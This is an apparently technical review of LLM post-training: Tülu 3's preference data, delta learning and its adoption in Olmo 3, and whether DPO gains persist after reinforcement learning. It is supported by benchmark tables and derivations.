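With its final data and settings, the preference stage improved the strong SFT model. The 8B average rose from 60.6 to 64.7 and the 70B average from 72.6 to 76.2. The later 405B model gained about two points on a slightly different set of tests. The final 8B settings match those of the best run on the early checkpoint, except for a larger batch size.

A large share of the average gain came from chat. AlpacaEval 2 rose by 21.1 points at 8B and 23.3 at 70B, which accounts for 1.8 points of the smaller model's 4.1-point gain and 1.9 points of the larger model's 3.6-point gain. Without that benchmark, the average gains would be 2.6 and 1.8 points, which would still be real improvements across a broad set of skills. At 8B, GSM8K and MATH rose by 8.1 and 10.5 points even though the mix had no persona mathematics pairs, but many of the general prompts were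 mathematical.

The team chose its data and settings using these same benchmarks, so it also kept a second suite that it did not look at during development. On five unseen benchmarks, the preference stage raised the 8B average from 29.9 to 31.9 and the 70B average from 41.0 to 44.4. About two thirds of the 70B gain comes from a single coding test with 148 problems. Adding more preference data also helped on the unseen suite on average, but the gains in mathematics did not carry over well. The 10.5-point rise on MATH at 8B corresponds to 0.7 points on DeepMind Mathematics, the unseen test. Lambert and colleagues think this is mainly because their models had learned to write LaTeX, which MATH often requires and DeepMind Mathematics does not. The reported checks on unseen benchmarks cover the training stages, the SFT data and the amount of preference data, but not the choice of loss.

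Training on Tülu 3's new preference mix gave scores 1.8 points higher than training on UltraFeedback at 8B and 3.3 points higher at 70B. If the comparison started from the final SFT models, UltraFeedback alone would have added about 2.3 points to the 8B model and only 0.3 to the 70B model. Djuhera and colleagues also found that the Tülu 3 pairs outperformed UltraFeedback. The mix has several times as many pairs as UltraFeedback, more varied prompts, newer responses, a different judge and some on-policy data, and neither study shows which of these differences is responsible.

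The Tülu 3 team took only the prompts from three preference datasets, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, and generated new responses and labels with their own pipeline. Training on the regenerated datasets produced better models than training on the originals. The prompts were the same, so the improvement must come from the responses or the labels. The responses are the more likely source because the differences between judges were small.

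The data also interact with the training settings. At 70B the team tried two mixes at two of the same learning rates, both on an older SFT checkpoint:

| Learning rate | Earlier mix | Final 70B mix |
|---|---|---|
| 5e-7 | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2e-7 | 71.17 | 74.35 |

The earlier mix scores 1.6 points higher than the final mix at the higher learning rate, the standard one at 8B, but 3.2 points lower at the lower rate. A team that fixed the learning rate to compare the data fairly could have rejected its best mix. The same caution applies to the data experiments at 8B, which changed the preference pairs without a published search for new settings each time.

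Lambert and colleagues suggest that the benefit was larger at 70B because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models less capable than the 70B model they were training. On this view, a strong model learns little from seeing one weak answer preferred to another. This explanation is plausible and fits the gain from regenerated responses, but they did not test it directly by varying the strength of the responses while holding constant the prompts, the number of pairs and the difference in quality within each pair.

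## How did delta learning go from a research paper into Olmo 3?

Lambert and colleagues doubted that pairs of weak answers can teach a strong model much, but *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (July 2025) claims that they can and tests this on Tülu 3 8B. On this view, a model learns from the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair, the "delta", so a chosen response can be useful even when the model would gain nothing from imitating it.

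Later in 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which had also produced Tülu 3, used delta learning to build the preference data for Olmo 3, its next family of fully open models. This is therefore the best-documented case of a preference method that researchers tested inside one complete recipe and then adopted in another. The paper's first author, Scott Geng, and three of his co-authors also worked on Olmo 3, so the adoption was not independent.

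### Learning from two weak answers

The delta learning hypothesis is that some natural preference pairs have two properties. First, the chosen response is better than the rejected one but no better than the model's own answers, so SFT on it hurts the model or at best does nothing. Second, preference tuning on the pairs still makes the model's answers better than the chosen responses. A few clear examples would confirm the hypothesis, since it is only that such pairs exist. A developer also needs to know how common they are and how to make them.

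The clearest example is a toy experiment that measures quality by the number of bold section headings in an answer. When prompted to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes 5.9 of them on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading, because the pairs taught the model to add headings but set no upper limit. Training on the reversed pairs instead lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

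The effects on general quality were much smaller. The team removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained two Llama models on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average score on eight benchmarks by 3.8 points for the 3B model and 7.8 for the 8B model, while DPO on the pairs raised it by 1.2 and 0.6. In another experiment, the team trained the 8B model with its own answers as the chosen responses and the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones, so no training example was better than what the 8B model could already write. DPO on these pairs raised the score by 0.4 points, and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it by 0.7. These results fit the hypothesis, but they are stronger evidence that SFT hurts than that DPO helps.

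### A proof for a simpler learner

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also proves that learning from the gap between two teachers can work in logistic regression. Each input $x$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and its true label depends only on the sign of its inner product with a fixed unit vector $\theta^*$. A model is another vector $\theta$, and its error rate is the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ divided by $\pi$. The student has cosine similarity $\alpha_0$ with $\theta^*$, and the two teachers have similarities $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$, with $\alpha_c>\alpha_r$. For every input, the better teacher's label is the chosen one and the worse teacher's label is the rejected one, even when the better teacher is wrong.

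The student minimizes $-(\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x))$. The gradient of each term contains the student's own prediction, but the two predictions cancel, and the average update points along

$$v_\Delta=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The part of $v_\Delta$ that points towards the truth has length $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive however bad both teachers are. The rest of $v_\Delta$ comes from the teachers' errors. A small step improves the student if

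$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,\langle\tilde\theta_0^{\perp},v_\Delta^{\perp}\rangle$$

where $\tilde\theta_0$ is the student's vector scaled to unit length and $\perp$ marks the part of a vector at right angles to $\theta^*$. The left side is the useful signal from the gap. The right side is large only when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. In high dimensions, randomly drawn errors are almost at right angles to each other, so most pairs of teachers meet the condition. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs do so once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

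The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. In that same example, if the three models' errors are unrelated and the dimension is very high, the student can reach at most about 80.2%. Longer training turns the student towards $v_\Delta$, which has an accuracy of 57%, below both teachers, so the proof depends on stopping early. The student can improve more when the teachers make similar errors, because shared errors cancel in the subtraction. If both teachers erred in exactly the same direction, $v_\Delta$ alone would be 85% accurate. Two models from one family probably share many errors, which may be one reason to pair a model with a smaller one from the same family.

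The proof also assumes noiseless, linearly separable labels, fresh data at every step, and a loss without DPO's reference model or sigmoid. It shows how a gap between two weak teachers can point in the right direction, but it can't be used to predict how much a language model will gain.

### The test inside Tülu 3

The larger experiment changed only the preference data in the Tülu 3 recipe. The team started from the released 8B SFT model, kept the recipe's prompts (264,806 after removing duplicates) and used length-normalized DPO. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct every rejected one. The team assumed the larger model's response was better, so it used no judge to compare them. This replaced Tülu 3's pool of strong models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judging, and it cut the computation for generating responses to about 6% of the original. GPT-4o rated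 the chosen responses 3.98 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 4.44 for those in Tülu 3's own data.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 3B (writes chosen responses) | Tülu 3 8B SFT | DPO on Qwen pairs | Tülu 3's own DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 69.5 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| PopQA (knowledge) | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| MATH | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
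| AlpacaEval 2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| IFEval | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 57.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| DROP | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter tests) | 87.4 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| Average | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

The two DPO models are effectively tied. Each leads on five benchmarks, they are equal on MATH, and without AlpacaEval 2 their averages are within 0.1 points of each other. To get the new model, the team tried four learning rates, two values of β and four dataset sizes, then kept the best of five random seeds. The Tülu 3 team also picked among seeds, but a 0.4-point lead after so much selection means little. A tie is still a strong result because the new model's data cost so much less.

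It is less clear that the chosen responses were weak. Qwen 2.5 3B has the same average as the SFT model, but scores twice as high on MATH and ten points higher on TruthfulQA. The gains on those two benchmarks could therefore come simply from training on good examples. IFEval is better evidence for the hypothesis, because DPO raised the student's score from 71.3 to 78.6 even though the model that wrote the chosen responses scores 64.0. The same holds for PopQA, though the gain is small.

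Results from weaker pairs also support this. Qwen 2.5 1.5B averages 11.4 points below the SFT model, yet training the student to prefer its responses to those of the 0.5B version raised the student's average from 57.2 to 59.3. Preferring Llama 3.2 3B responses to 1B responses raised the average to 61.1 and GSM8K from 76.0 to 81.5, although Llama 3B itself scores 75.7 on GSM8K. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), a set of slides on taking this work from research to practice, reports that SFT on the Llama 3B responses instead lowered GSM8K to 70.3, and SFT on the 1B responses lowered it to 46.4.

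### How large a gap, and how good a chosen response?

The team then ran an experiment close to the one needed to test Lambert and colleagues' explanation. Using 100,000 prompts, it built 21 preference datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always with the larger model's response as the chosen one. It used GPT-4o's ratings to measure the gap between chosen and rejected responses in each dataset, and tuned the learning rate and β separately for each.

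The student's score rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. Tülu 3's data and the 3B-over-1.5B pairs are both past that point, which would explain why they tie. The quality of the chosen response mattered up to roughly the student's own level, but very little above it. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger that model was. Even so, the best DPO run with chosen responses from the 3B model gained more than SFT on responses from the 72B model. Tülu 3's SFT data already included strong examples, so the student may have had little left to learn from imitating more of them.

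A positive quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses does not always improve the student. The student got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model. During those runs, the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. The team suspects that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. So the rejected response should probably be bad in absolute terms as well as worse than the chosen one.

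These results also show a smaller benefit when the chosen response was well below the student's level, so they do not refute Lambert and colleagues' explanation for the larger gain at 70B. No one trained a 70B student on the 21 datasets.

GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of the 3B-over-1.5B pairs. Using its labels for training didn't improve results on these pairs, scoring 62.9 compared with 63.4 for the size rule. The team also used preference pairs from the same two Qwen models to train the SFT version of OLMo 2 7B, Ai2's previous model. This raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for OLMo 2's own preference data.

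### Olmo 3 Think

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main kinds of assistant, each in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The Think models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

The team had a practical reason to choose delta learning for Think. Tülu 3's judged pipeline needs responses from many different models, and few open models show their reasoning traces. Most open reasoning recipes had skipped preference tuning. In the release post, Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025), Lambert argues that many of them probably lost performance as a result. He also notes that Hugging Face's SmolLM3 had arrived at a very similar method, with the same two models writing the chosen and rejected responses.

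Those models were Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, both in thinking mode. Most of the prompts came from the Instruct model's SFT data, and the rest came from UltraFeedback and another open dataset. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chosen responses by topic and for mentions of other models' identities. They left the rejected responses unfiltered because a flawed one may make the contrast more useful. They also removed prompts that overlapped with their benchmarks. The resulting dataset, Dolci Think DPO, has 200,000 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code, science, instruction following and safety. They labeled the roughly 12,000 safety pairs by model size too, although the larger model's answer may not be the safer one.

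Reasoning traces are long, so experiments with them take a lot of compute. To reduce this, the team compared prompt mixes using short answers without traces, then generated traces only for the three best mixes. They used Tülu 3's length-normalized DPO loss with the same β of 5, but trained the 7B model at a learning rate of 8e-8, about a sixth of Tülu 3's.

### Contrast or imitation?

To see where the gain came from, Ettinger and colleagues trained two copies of a 7B SFT checkpoint from development, one with further SFT on the chosen responses and the other with DPO on the same responses paired with the rejected ones.

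| Benchmark | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 7B SFT checkpoint | More SFT on chosen | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.8 | 55.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BigBench-Hard | 90.6 | 41.5 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 64.7 | 27.2 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 78.2 | 29.8 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| AGI Eval (exam questions) | 90.2 | 59.2 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
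| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.0 | 15.2 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 80.3 | 11.2 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval+ | 90.9 | 14.8 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 89.6 | 34.4 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| IFEval | 87.4 | 62.3 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average | 83.2 | 35.1 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

Both copies saw the same good answers, but SFT lowered all ten scores while DPO raised seven. Exposure to Qwen3 32B's reasoning therefore doesn't explain the benefit by itself. DPO must have gained something from the bad answers, or from the way its loss uses the good ones. DPO also increased the share of AIME problems that the 7B model could solve at least once in up to 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model more consistent.

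This situation differs from the one in the original hypothesis, however. Qwen3 32B scores 13 points higher on average than the checkpoint, so its responses are weak only in the sense that imitating them did not help. In the Tülu 3 experiments, SFT on a stronger model's responses did help. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the checkpoint had already learned from better data, the traces of two strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. This is plausible because the team had checked many of those traces for correctness.

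The training could also explain part of the drop. The 7B model's original SFT stage used a learning rate about 600 times as high as its DPO stage. If the additional SFT ran at a similar rate, it changed the model much more than DPO did, with no reference model to limit the change. Running SFT on the chosen responses at much lower learning rates would show how much of the 5.8-point drop comes from the responses. More SFT on the original data would show how much comes from further training of any kind.

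The comparison also lacks the controls that made the toy experiment convincing, namely reversed pairs and pairs of equal quality. The rejected responses all come from one very weak model, whose average is 48 points below the chosen model's, although the earlier work suggested that a much smaller gap would have been enough. A run with rejected responses from a mid-sized Qwen3 model would test whether a smaller gap is also enough for reasoning traces. A run with chosen responses from a model weaker than the checkpoint would test the original claim. Without these runs, the Olmo 3 result shows that contrast can help where further imitation, as the team carried it out, does not, but it doesn't show that the size of the gap is what mattered.

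### Judged pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct

The Instruct models needed more than one pair of Qwen models. The team first tried updating the judged pipeline from Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and updating the pool of models that wrote the responses. The new pairs did no better than the old OLMo 2 data. Ettinger and colleagues think the new pool was too good, so the chosen and rejected responses no longer differed enough.

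They made two changes to restore the contrast. They required every set of responses to include some from weak models, and they used the judge's lowest-rated response as the rejected one, whereas the Tülu 3 pipeline had picked a lower-rated response at random. They also generated pairs with Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, this time with thinking turned off, and then combined the two kinds of pairs.

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | BigBench-Hard | MATH | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
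|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (7B SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 17.9 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 12.7 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Updated judged pipeline | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 14.7 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| Same, weak models always included | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 18.2 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| Same, lowest-rated response rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 19.1 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 22.0 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
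| Judged and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 21.1 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Together the two changes added two points to the judged pipeline's score. This is the best evidence in Olmo 3 that contrast itself matters, because the pipeline stayed the same while the rejected responses got worse. Each change alone added only about a point, which could partly be noise. The chosen responses may also have changed slightly, since the judge was picking from a different set.

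The simple Qwen3 pairs matched the improved judged pairs on average, doing better on mathematics and worse on instruction following. Ettinger and colleagues call the two kinds complementary, and combining them keeps most of the strengths of both. But more than two thirds of the combination's 2.8-point lead over the Qwen3 pairs comes from BigBench-Hard, where it scores 66.9 and neither kind alone exceeds 54. On the other eight benchmarks, the lead averages 1.0 point. The BigBench-Hard gain is probably real, because the released 7B model also rose from 51.0 to 69.3 on that benchmark in its DPO stage. It is unclear, though, why two datasets that each add little there add so much together.

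The team also wanted the Instruct models to handle longer conversations, so it extended prompts from Tülu 3's preference data into 10,000 multi-turn conversations. In half of them, a language model wrote follow-up requests to the original prompt, and in the other half, related questions or paraphrases served as earlier turns. The two conversations in a pair differ only in the last turn, so the preference compares only those last turns. They came from either GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 or the two Qwen3 models. The comparison of preference data above does not isolate the effect of these conversations.

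### What went wrong on the way

Several problems appeared only when the method became part of a product. For example, Geng and Lambert report that some models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, which the original eleven benchmarks could not detect. The identity filter on chosen responses addresses this.

Another was length. Geng and Lambert describe models that did better on hallucination benchmarks but seemed to hallucinate more when people used them, and they trace this to length bias. In Olmo 3's unfiltered preference data, the chosen response was often much longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the difference was at least 564 tokens. As with the bold headings, DPO can train a model to write longer responses as well as better ones, and the model can end up writing too much. This risk didn't show up in the original Tülu 3 test because its small models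 sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, which made the rejected responses longer on average (777 tokens) than the chosen ones (709).

For the chat and multi-turn pairs, Ettinger and colleagues therefore kept only those whose two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Answers became much shorter, and scores fell on benchmarks that reward long working, such as MATH and AIME. The team accepted the lower scores because they almost always preferred the more concise model in informal tests. This choice turned out to help in the reinforcement learning stage.

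The team also found no simple rule for choosing prompts, and Geng and Lambert sum up prompt mixing as "wtf". Adding more code prompts lowered the scores on code, presumably because the two responses to a code prompt don't always differ in a way that teaches anything about code. The team built nine mixes by hand and picked the best by experiment.

More data did not reliably help either. With Qwen3 pairs, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and ZebraLogic peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 examples, while AIME 2024 scores kept improving beyond that. The team trained for a single epoch, so the size of the dataset also set the length of training, and it searched over size and learning rate together. The best size depended on the model, and the final models used more than 100,000 pairs: 150,000 for 7B Think, 200,000 for 32B Think, and all 260,000 for 7B Instruct. The learning rate for 7B Instruct was also more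 than twelve times that of 7B Think.

There were also engineering failures at larger scale. Geng and Lambert list fixes to communication between GPUs, to how the training software split the model across them, and to details of the forward pass. Such a bug can make a good preference method look bad, and a small research run may never trigger it.

The hardest problem to foresee came from SFT, the stage before DPO. A research paper can hold the SFT model fixed, as the Tülu 3 test did, but in Olmo 3 other people were improving it at the same time. For example, the team found that starting the Instruct model's SFT from the Think SFT model raised its average by 3.3 points. Geng and Lambert report that one SFT model could score lower than another and still end up far ahead after DPO. They give no scores for this, but if it happens often, choosing an SFT checkpoint by its benchmark results before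 DPO can discard the one that would do better after DPO.

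## Does the gain survive the reinforcement learning that follows?

In both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, reinforcement learning (RL) follows the preference stage and trains some of the same skills. If RL alone could have produced the same improvements, the preference stage adds nothing to the finished model, even if scores rise right after that stage. The preference stage could also help the finished model more than those scores suggest, if it leaves the model better able to learn from RL.

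### A test with four models

Reports on complete recipes usually give scores after SFT, after preference tuning and after RL. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, report that the 32B Olmo 3.1 Instruct model scored 42.2 on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT, 69.7 after DPO and 59.8 after RL. The 9.9-point drop during RL is more than a third of the 27.5 points gained during DPO. But if RL would have lowered the SFT model's score by the same amount, DPO's full advantage would still be there at the end. Checking this requires a fourth model that goes straight from SFT to RL.

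The four models form a two-by-two design, with and without the preference stage and with and without RL. If $S$ is a model's score, then

$$\text{gain before RL}=S(\text{SFT+DPO})-S(\text{SFT})$$

$$\text{gain after RL}=S(\text{SFT+DPO+RL})-S(\text{SFT+RL})$$

DPO's gain after RL minus its gain before RL measures how the two stages interact. If the difference is zero, DPO adds the same amount with or without RL. If it is negative, RL partly makes up for a missing preference stage, and if the gain after RL is zero, DPO didn't improve the finished model. If the difference is positive, the model improved more from RL because it went through DPO first. Researchers can use the same design to compare two preference methods by adding the second method to the runs that would otherwise have no preference stage.

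### Olmo 3's four models

Ettinger and colleagues trained all four models for the 7B version of Olmo 3 Think, with 1,000 steps in each RL run. They used a version of GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and each answer receives a reward. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Programs check answers on mathematics, code and instruction following, but another language model grades general chat, so not all of the reward is strictly verifiable.

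| Average of ten benchmarks | Without RL | With RL | Added by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 | 1.8 |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |
| Gain from DPO | 2.6 | 2.2 | |

On average, most of the gain from DPO remained after RL. DPO without RL scored higher (72.7) than RL without DPO (71.9). Ettinger and colleagues conclude that DPO gives RL a stronger starting point, and the averages support that. They also write that preference tuning "primes" the model for RL, which suggests that RL improves a model more after DPO. On average, though, RL added slightly less to the DPO model than to the SFT model.

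The results on individual benchmarks are less stable than the average.

| Benchmark | Gain from DPO before RL | Gain from DPO after RL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| BigBench-Hard | −0.4 | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| GPQA | +2.8 | +7.5 | +4.7 |
| ZebraLogic | +2.7 | −0.2 | −2.9 |
| AGI Eval | +1.9 | +1.6 | −0.3 |
| AIME 2025 | +5.1 | +1.8 | −3.3 |
| AIME 2024 | +5.0 | +3.2 | −1.8 |
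| HumanEval+ | +3.2 | +2.0 | −1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | +7.3 | +2.7 | −4.6 |
| IFEval | −2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

Before RL, about four fifths of DPO's total gain came from the four mathematics and coding benchmarks (the two AIME years, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench), where its lead averaged 5.2 points. After RL, that lead was 2.4 points, so the model without DPO had made up roughly half of its deficit there. The average gain across all benchmarks survived nearly intact only because the gain rose on GPQA and BigBench-Hard, which now account for half of the total gain. On the other eight benchmarks, the average gain fell from 2.9 points to 1.4.

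The GPQA result is less certain than the BigBench-Hard result. RL lowered the SFT model's GPQA score from 45.8 to 42.7 and raised the DPO model's from 48.6 to 50.2. The released 7B Think model, which also went through DPO and then RL, scores only 46.2. If 46.2 is closer to what this combination normally gives, DPO's gain on GPQA after RL would be 3.5 points instead of 7.5, and its average gain would be 1.8 instead of 2.2. On BigBench-Hard, the released model's 86.6 is close to the 86.8 in the four-model comparison. There is no similar check on the model that skipped DPO.

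Ettinger and colleagues state that the scores in this comparison come from single evaluation runs. The two rows without RL match scores they report elsewhere as means of three runs, so the gain before RL is probably better measured than the gain after it. They also ran RL training only once from each starting point. With so few runs, the 0.4-point drop in the average gain is too small to interpret, and even the remaining 2.2-point gain could differ in a second pair of runs.

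The two RL runs also used different data. Before each run, the team had the starting model attempt every prompt eight times and removed the prompts it solved in more than 62.5% of attempts, because easy problems teach little. The DPO model solved some problems that the SFT model did not, so the filtered datasets differed. Developers would filter this way in practice, so the comparison between the two recipes is fair, but it does not isolate the effect of the starting model. To check this, the team also trained the SFT model on the data filtered using the DPO model. The results were similar, so the filtering probably explains little of the gap.

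### Where the advantage lasts

Ettinger and colleagues tracked three benchmarks to see how the gap changed during RL. On AlpacaEval 2, which RL hardly improved, the DPO model started ahead and stayed ahead. On OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems, both models finished at about the same level. OMEGA's training set had supplied 15,000 of the roughly 105,000 RL prompts. On AIME 2025, RL helped the DPO model only a little, and the SFT model came close to catching up. In the four-model comparison, RL added 4.8 points to the SFT model's AIME 2025 score and 1.5 to the DPO model's.

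How much of a preference gain survives RL therefore depends partly on which skills the RL data cover and which skills the evaluation measures. The ten-benchmark average excludes AlpacaEval 2, which would probably have increased DPO's measured gain after RL. Testing only the skills that RL trains most directly would have reduced that gain. GPQA and BigBench-Hard fit none of the three cases, because DPO's lead on them grew during RL.

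Ettinger and colleagues go further and write that the SFT model never ends up ahead of the DPO model after RL. But in their four-model comparison, the SFT model is slightly ahead after RL on ZebraLogic (63.1 to 62.9) and IFEval (82.8 to 82.3). Both leads are small enough to be noise, so a safer claim is that skipping DPO never produced a clear advantage. On IFEval, DPO had lowered the score by two points before RL, and RL removed most of that deficit, as it removed much of DPO's lead elsewhere.

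In Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues found that the SFT model reached the same verifiable reward under RLVR as the stronger DPO model, but moved further from its starting point to get there. A weaker model can therefore catch up on the task that RL trains, but the two finished models may not have been equally good overall, because reward on the training problems is a narrower measure than a benchmark average.

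If the SFT model in Olmo 3 was still catching up after 1,000 steps, a longer run would have left DPO with a smaller advantage. Some results suggest that more RL could have improved the models further. The released 7B model scores 88.2 on IFEval and 66.5 on ZebraLogic, compared with 82.3 and 62.9 for the comparison model trained with the same three stages. At 32B, the team first stopped RL after 750 steps and later continued to 2,300, which raised IFBench, a second test of instruction following, from 47.6 to 68.1, and performance had still not levelled off. A four-model comparison at the end of a run that long would be a stricter test than the one at 1,000 steps.

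Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found a case in which RL made the stage before it unnecessary, although that stage was SFT rather than a preference method. They pretrained a 1B model from scratch and applied RL to each saved checkpoint, either directly or after SFT. When the SFT data had one worked solution per problem, both routes reached about the same accuracy on GSM8K for checkpoints that had seen at least 10 billion tokens. With about 23 solutions per problem, SFT followed by RL had the best accuracy on a single attempt. Direct RL also compared less well with SFT on the harder problems of MATH.

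This suggests that RL can replace an earlier stage when the model can already find good answers by trial and error, but that the earlier stage still helps when its data contain something the model would rarely find that way. The same may be true of preference data, though the study had no preference stage. That would fit the results for Olmo 3 on OMEGA, where practice on similar problems was enough to close the gap.

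### Less varied answers, but more problems solved

There was reason to expect DPO to prepare a model poorly for RL, because RL can only reinforce answers that the model writes. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, no answer is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Ettinger and colleagues found that the DPO model had lower entropy than the SFT model, meaning it concentrated its probability on fewer alternatives. A model that keeps writing similar answers might never produce a rare correct one.

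To see whether this had happened, they measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is right. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling a larger number $n$ of answers and counting the correct ones, $c$:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If one of ten sampled answers is correct, pass@1 is 10% and pass@5 is 50%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

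DPO raised pass@k on AIME for values of $k$ up to 32, even though it made the answers less varied. Ettinger and colleagues take this as a sign that the DPO model remained a strong starting point for RL, citing earlier work that suggests RLVR can turn pass@k into pass@1 under certain conditions. On this view, RL mainly trains a model to reliably give correct answers that it could already find occasionally, so a model that can find more of them has more to gain.

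GRPO's arithmetic makes this plausible. A group is useful only if it contains both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $G$ answers, the chance of a useful group is $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this is about 8% if the model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, and about 34% if it solves it once in twenty. A preference stage that makes rare successes somewhat more common can therefore give RL many more useful groups on hard problems.

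Bansal and colleagues add some support. When RL followed SFT, single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K improved but pass@32 fell, as one would expect if RL mainly concentrated the model on answers it could already find. RL applied directly to a pretrained checkpoint improved both, so RL doesn't always cause this narrowing. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before direct RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

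For Olmo 3, however, higher pass@k is consistent with the DPO model finishing ahead on both AIME tests, but it doesn't explain why the lead shrank or why RL lowered the DPO model's AIME 2024 score from 74.6 to 73.2. If the higher pass@k had given RL more to turn into reliable answers, the DPO model should have improved more than the SFT model, at least on these problems. Each AIME year also has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises pass@32 by over three points.

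### When a better SFT model finishes behind

Choosing a checkpoint by its score before RL assumes that the ranking will still hold afterwards. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues tested this assumption for SFT in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025). They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT on worked mathematics solutions and then with GRPO, using more than a million GPU hours. Some experiments varied the number of SFT examples and how often they were repeated. Others kept the training settings fixed and changed the examples. They ran RL at least four times for each recipe and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, with 64 answers per question.

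Models that scored higher after SFT often scored higher after RL, but there were clear exceptions. Mistral-NeMo-12B scored higher after eight epochs of SFT than after two on the same data, but the eight-epoch version was visibly worse after RL. Training it on only the shortest solutions raised its SFT score faster than training it on randomly chosen ones, but its final score was significantly lower. For Qwen3-4B, adding SFT examples substantially raised the score before RL but barely changed the score after RL. In one set of experiments with Llama-3-8B, differences in the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

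Kang and colleagues then looked for a better predictor. For each group of models, they compared the rankings before and after RL using a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the two orders are identical.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Rank correlation with final score: pass@1 | Rank correlation with final score: pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and epochs | Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
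| Amount of data and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

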